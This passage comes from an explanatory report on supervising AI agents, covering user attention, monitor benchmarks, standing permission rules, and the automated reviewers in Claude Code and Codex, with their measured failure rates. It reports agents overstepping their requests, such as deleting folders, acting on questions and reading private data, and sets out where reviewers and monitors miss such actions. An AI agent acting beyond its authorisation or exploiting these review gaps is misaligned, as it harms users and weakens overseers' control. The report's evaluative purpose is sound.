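Users who watch the agent work should be more likely to notice such actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 mock websites, each containing a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recorded video that showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions on the website in another. They could pause the video, approve by letting it play, or disagree by skipping ahead.

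Eight of the 22 participants said they had to switch back and forth between the panels and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out the reason for one click leaves less attention for the next. Tang and colleagues relied on these self-reports and didn't count missed actions. People can't report an action they never knew about, so they may have missed more than they said.

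Supervisors also looked mainly where the agent was looking. Several paid attention only to the product it had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants said no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Supervisors almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices until something looked odd.

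Even so, in 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two. (Tang and colleagues reported 14 improvements, apparently by counting the ties.) The agent's own behavior probably explains some of the difference. On one website where an extra item appeared in the shopping cart, 70% of people working alone avoided buying it, compared with all of the supervisors. Operator had also avoided that trick in an earlier test without a supervisor, so supervisors may only have had to let it continue.

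Watching a short video in a research session is also easier than supervising an agent through a long job. In an interview study that preceded the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants described giving an agent a task and then doing something else. One scrolled through YouTube while OpenAI's Codex worked.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies isolates the moment when an agent stops suggesting and starts acting. *Looks Fine to Me* measured errors in work that people had requested, Mittal and colleagues collected ratings, and Tang and colleagues studied manipulative websites. In the experiments on permission prompts, people were told that an action was waiting. Li and colleagues came closer by testing whether people noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent, but an attack is different from an agent treating an ordinary question as an instruction.

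A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Participants would plan a week with an assistant connected to a practice calendar. Each would ask something like "What would happen if we moved the meeting?", and in some conversations the assistant would move it. One group would get no signal that it had done so, another would get a sentence from the model, and a third would get a receipt from the software. The researchers would record whether each person noticed the change, and how quickly. In other conversations the assistant would only make a suggestion, which would show how many people wrongly believe that it has acted.

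Asking people to watch for unrequested changes would make them more vigilant than usual, so the researchers could instead ask at the end where each meeting now stood. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that notices 40% of the time and one that notices 60% of the time, they would need about 97 people per group. Three groups would require about 290 people, slightly fewer than Li and colleagues recruited.

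### Receipts and summaries of changes

If people often miss an action as it happens, the interface can show it to them soon afterwards. A receipt on Danielle's phone with the words "Voice message sent" and the employee's name would have shown the couple what had happened, even if nobody heard a speaker. If the employee had already listened, the receipt would have come too late to keep the conversation private, but the couple could have unplugged the devices before another message went out.

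Long jobs need a summary, since nobody will read 300 receipts. The summary of a desktop clean-up could start with the changes that are hardest to reverse: "Deleted 1 folder: Family photos, 38 GB, not in the trash. Moved 212 files." A chronological list could leave the deletion at line 140. As with a receipt for a single action, the software should compile the summary, in this case from what changed on the disk.

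After an agent changed more than the task called for, one of Mittal and colleagues' participants stopped relying on the agent's summary and now reviews a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files before saving the work permanently. For agents that use websites, where there may be no files to compare, Mittal and colleagues suggest screenshots or a short video replay.

Showing people the evidence won't always be enough, because some people in *Looks Fine to Me* had evidence of a defect in front of them and didn't recognise it. A summary might work better if it put each change beside the request it was supposed to serve. For example, "You asked to organise the desktop" followed by "this folder is no longer on the computer" is harder to misread than either line alone.

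### Monitors that pick out consequential choices

Another approach is to have a second model read the record of an agent's work and point out decisions the user should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for such monitors. It has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

In the first part, the researchers removed requirements from a project's specification, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text didn't cover. In the second, they made five changes to a project's code that contradicted its specification but still passed its tests, much like the silent defects above. The third used real sessions in which a user had objected to something a coding agent did. The monitor saw each session only up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user should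 check. In one example, an agent's clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that organizes the raw record before the monitor reads it, grouping each request with the actions the agent took and what it then reported. On the real sessions, seven of the eight models they tested matched the user's objection better with this tool, but the best score was still only 0.518 out of 1. With the unsorted record, three of the models did worse on long sessions, where a person most needs the help. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

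A monitor also has to stay quiet when nothing needs checking. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. If b is the share of all sessions that contain such a decision, T the share of those that the monitor flags and F the share of the others that it flags, the proportion of its alerts that are correct is

b × T / (b × T + (1 − b) × F).

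The last column of the table applies this formula with b set to 5%, an invented figure. The other columns show results with the sorting tool.

| Monitor | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | Correct alerts if 5% of sessions need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 15% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every decision, so it caught nearly all of those worth raising, but its alerts would give the user almost no information. With GLM-5.3, a user would read between five and six false alerts for each correct one, and the monitor would still miss almost half of the decisions worth raising. Users who get that many false alerts may well start dismissing alerts, as they do with permission prompts.

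The monitors did better when they had a written specification to compare with the agent's work. In the part of the benchmark with altered code, GLM-5.3 flagged 76% of the projects it should have flagged and 12% of those it shouldn't have. Everyday requests rarely come with such a precise specification. "Clean up the desktop" doesn't specify which folders matter, so a monitor would have to infer that the photographs did, which the agent failed to do.

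Sun and colleagues didn't test whether people make better decisions with these alerts. In the real sessions, they used users' objections to identify the decisions worth raising, so somebody had noticed each of them. The benchmark therefore can't show how well a monitor would find actions that users miss, a limitation that is hard to avoid.

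## Standing rules and automated review in place of prompts

To ask users less often, products mostly rely on standing rules or automated review. A standing rule, such as "never delete anything", is a user's advance decision about whether a kind of action is allowed, needs approval or is forbidden.

Standing rules and automated review both remove prompts, and each missing prompt is one less sign that the agent is acting. Someone who has allowed calendar changes knows, at least until they forget the rule, that the agent may move the meeting with Dana without asking, but they don't know when. Someone who relies on automated review also can't fully predict which actions will run, because a model decides case by case.

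### Rules people write, and rules they inherit

ChatGPT's permission levels are standing rules for connected apps. The level is "Allow low-risk actions" if no other setting applies, so many users have a rule they didn't choose. OpenAI says that actions such as sending a message, editing or deleting a file, changing who has access to something, and buying things may need extra review. Users can choose the level, but OpenAI's systems judge which actions are low-risk, so the rule works much like automated review.

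In Anthropic's browser extension, a rule can cover a whole website. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that after a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Sending a message isn't on that list, so a rule that someone sets while Claude is sorting a webmail inbox could also let it send replies without asking.

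Programmers write broad rules too. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with python", which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete or upload files. It doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but either way, at least roughly half of the people with rules had given the agent almost free use of the shell. OpenAI found similarly broad rules among its own staff, including one person's rule that always let the agent start a second copy of itself with its restrictions off.

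### How Claude's auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode sorts Claude Code's tool calls into three groups. Calls that only read or search, or that match a user's narrow allow rules, run immediately. Edits to files inside the current project also run immediately, since the user can review them in the version history. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to a separate model called the classifier.

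The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results that tools return. This keeps the agent's arguments, and any instructions planted in a web page, from influencing its decision. It also means the classifier lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

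The classifier first gives each action a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions that check flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust outside code or services without good reason, bypass review or interfere with other people's work. After looking for exceptions, it checks whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. Taking questions literally would have helped some of the users whose questions the agent acted on. A strict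 literal reading of "Can you move my 3 pm?" would stop something the user wanted, though a calendar edit might not match a blocking rule.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running from a script with nobody to ask, it ends the run. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

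### From an option to the default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as an opt-in preview for customers on one business plan, and by 10 July every Claude Code user could choose it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions, unless the user or an employer had fixed another setting. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, later versions start in auto mode on every plan, and a downloaded project can't turn it on through its own settings files.

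On 22 October, Anthropic announced that from the following week auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This extended automated review from programmers to people who use Claude for email and calendars. In auto mode, Claude may send email without asking first, so users whose new sessions open in that mode may never see the approval prompt that the Google connectors show by default.

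The browser guide sensibly advises users to "stay close" when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. But those tasks make up most of what an everyday assistant does outside a conversation, and auto mode exists so that people don't have to watch closely.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain files and run local commands freely but has to ask the user before going further. With Auto-review, a second agent answers those requests instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

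| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading, editing project files and calls that narrow user rules allow | Requests to leave the sandbox that would otherwise wait for the user |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the tools' results |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
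| How it starts | By default in new sessions | The user turns it on |

The last row shows the biggest difference for anyone who never opens the settings. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review and then select it. OpenAI recommends starting with ordinary approval requests for most tasks.

When auto-review blocks an action, the user can approve that one action for one retry. The reviewer then checks it again, treats the approval as evidence and, unusually, can still refuse.

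Automated review rarely interrupts the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Codex takes 9,280 of these inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer route four times and stops to ask the user three times, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

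### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real use comes from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

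These are shares of flagged sessions, not rates for ordinary sessions. Even the comparison between them is uncertain, because each share depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 20 with serious harm, all of them flagged. If the systems also flagged 297 harmless manual sessions and 813 harmless auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 20/317 = 6.3% and 20/833 = 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the systems flagged every session in which the classifier blocked an attempt. Anthropic doesn't say what triggered the flags or how many sessions it examined.

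Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional then. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. And a "manual" session may have had few prompts if its user had written a rule that allowed any Python command. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if people gave auto mode longer and riskier jobs. The figures are some reassurance that automated review didn't make things worse, but they aren't enough to conclude that it more than halved the harm.

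### Yan's comparison of three designs

We can learn little from coding agents about how people without technical training would use these controls on everyday tasks. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, which involved sorting the inbox and calendar, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The day's requests called for 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

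One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

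| | User approves every action | Model reviews first | User's standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, most of the requested actions went through and people reported feeling in control. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but they didn't reliably save time over a single day when the time spent writing the rules was included.

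The rules blocked less because most of them just prompted people to decide. Of the 140 rules that people set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". "Ask" rules turned 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions into prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The next table shows how often people approved each action when prompted.

| Overreach action | User approves every action | Model reviews first | User's standing rules |
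|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
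| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of this gap arises because people who set "never" didn't see a prompt, which left more lenient people in the last column. But the 39.6% in the earlier table counts everyone in the group, including those whose rules blocked actions automatically, so selection can't explain the weaker blocking overall. Approval fatigue is also unlikely to explain it, since people with standing rules answered far fewer prompts than people who approved every action. The experiment wasn't designed to find the reason, but perhaps people who had written an "ask" rule felt that the prompt was already protecting them, and so answered it less carefully.

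Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. The user might be glad of a call to the airport, and saying yes to a clear question does authorise the action. But even excluding that call, people with standing rules approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% and 40% in the other groups. In 56 cases, someone had said before the task that the assistant should never do something, then set an "ask" rule and got a prompt for it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or found it harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding offer than to reject the idea in general.

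A "never" rule for private information would have stopped both attempts to read it without blocking anything the user had requested. Only 10 of 35 people chose it. That is understandable, because they couldn't know what would come up that day, and "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 requested actions. Yan suggests letting the system propose narrower rules based on a user's repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. People might be willing to commit to rules like these.

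Yan's recruitment is a weakness because only the first participants were assigned to the three designs at random. Yan then recruited more people for standing rules alone, to bring that group closer in size to the others, and these later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. Among the 94 people assigned at random, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action, so the later recruitment didn't create the result. But that estimate rests on only 16 people with standing rules, and nobody in the study had money or private messages at stake.

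The 53.9% understates how well automated review did in this experiment. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three that the user had requested, and people then approved nearly half of the overreach. Blocking all ten would have stopped the overreach, but also the requested actions, including the ride to the airport. Claude's auto mode blocks first and may ask afterwards, so Yan's result for this group doesn't apply directly to it.

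### Connecting a rule to the right tools

A rule like "never delete anything" needs software that can recognise which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan assigned the categories by hand. In a separate test, a language model labelled real tools by their consequences, using each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Labels from a tool's own developer, like those in the Model Context Protocol, aren't reliable enough for this, so a working product would need a similar automatic labeller.

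Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison with the model's labels. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action using the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user whenever the model's confidence was low cut the misses to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that caused an interruption to 7%. Most of the errors remained because the model had made them with high confidence.

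The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools: when it labelled ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. Yan deliberately picked many ambiguous tools, so 14% is probably too high for a typical set. Still, a user who writes "never" expects no exceptions, and a rule that depends on labels like these may allow some. For the actions that matter most, removing the tool or the account's permission to use it would be safer.

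### Judging harm without knowing what the user meant

A dangerous command often looks dangerous, but the command alone doesn't show whether the user wanted it. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

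Independent tests with vaguer requests found many more misses. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 software tasks that deliberately leave the limits of the request unclear. Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded those limits, partly because many of these were edits to project files, which the classifier never sees. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the limits and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were much harder than ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since April.

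*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the same tasks in November on newer versions of three products. The automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Statistically, none of the three was clearly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

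These figures make the reviewers look worse than they are, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in what the agent had read. Someone who asks an agent to delete old test files for a project may mean only their own, but neither the agent nor the reviewer can tell. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence included, they attempted no out-of-scope actions.

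This result seems the most useful one for everyday assistants. An instruction like "Clear my Thursday afternoon, but only meetings I organised" gives both the agent and the reviewer a limit to apply. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user would probably forget some. An assistant could ask one question about limits at the start of a job, which would take less of the user's attention than a prompt at every step.

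Stating the limits still doesn't help if the reviewer gives low risk more weight than permission. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer judged 30 actions to be poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. OpenAI's approach encourages this, because the company says that in its own work the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. A harmless action that nobody requested therefore passes, such as deleting unimportant emails, as Emily's agent did in the invented case from Zhang and colleagues.

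Agents that work by clicking on a screen are harder to review. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) found that the best reviewer tested judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly. When the same reviewer supervised an agent through 45 complete tasks, the number finished unsafely fell only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), and the share finished safely stayed at 62.2%. The models are about a year old and newer ones may do better, but high accuracy on single actions does not guarantee safer tasks.

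Defenders of automated review can reply that the people it replaces, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, approve most dangerous commands anyway. This argument is strong for plainly dangerous actions but weaker for overreach, because the user knows what they meant and the automated reviewer has to guess. Anthropic partly accepts this. It says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

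### Approvals that nobody sees

Even a prompt that the user approves without reading is a sign that the agent is about to act, and automated review removes that sign. The user may think they are still discussing whether to move a meeting when the agent has already moved it, even if the review correctly classified the move as safe.

However, by Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For these users, automated review adds a check where they had removed the prompts. Because it rarely interrupts them (Codex asks three questions in 10,000 actions), they may pay more attention to its questions than to frequent routine prompts.

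This reply is fair for programmers who had already switched prompts off. It is less fair for someone who uses Claude for email, never touched the settings and moved to auto mode because the default changed. That person has lost a signal they may have been using. Receipts marked as automatically approved would restore some of that signal without adding another prompt, but they would arrive too late to stop an email.

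### Who decides what counts as risky

A company that supplies the reviewer also decides how risky an action must be before the reviewer blocks it. The company's interests only partly match the user's. Its product is annoying if it blocks too much, and more valuable if it can run unattended for a long time. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. If the reviewer lets through an email that should not have been sent, the harm falls on the user and the recipient.

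Companies also chose when to show prompts, so they were always setting some threshold. Automated review makes that threshold harder to see, because a user who gets no prompts has little idea how close an action came to being blocked. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users change the criteria. OpenAI publishes Codex's review policy, which users can replace with their own unless an employer has set one. Anthropic lets Claude Code users add blocking rules, exceptions and a list of trusted services. These options suit people who are comfortable editing a configuration file, and Yan's participants left most decisions open even when given four plain-language choices.

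Anthropic's browser guide lists purchases and permanent deletions among the things Claude in Chrome may not do, even if the user allows them. Fixed limits like these are easy to understand and don't depend on anyone's attention, but they also block users who do want the agent to buy something.

Standing rules and automated review can also work together. In Claude Code, a user's "deny" and "ask" rules apply before the classifier reviews an action, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. A user could forbid permanent deletion, require the agent to ask before sending anything to a client, and leave routine commands to the classifier. The questions would rarely interrupt the user because few messages go to clients.
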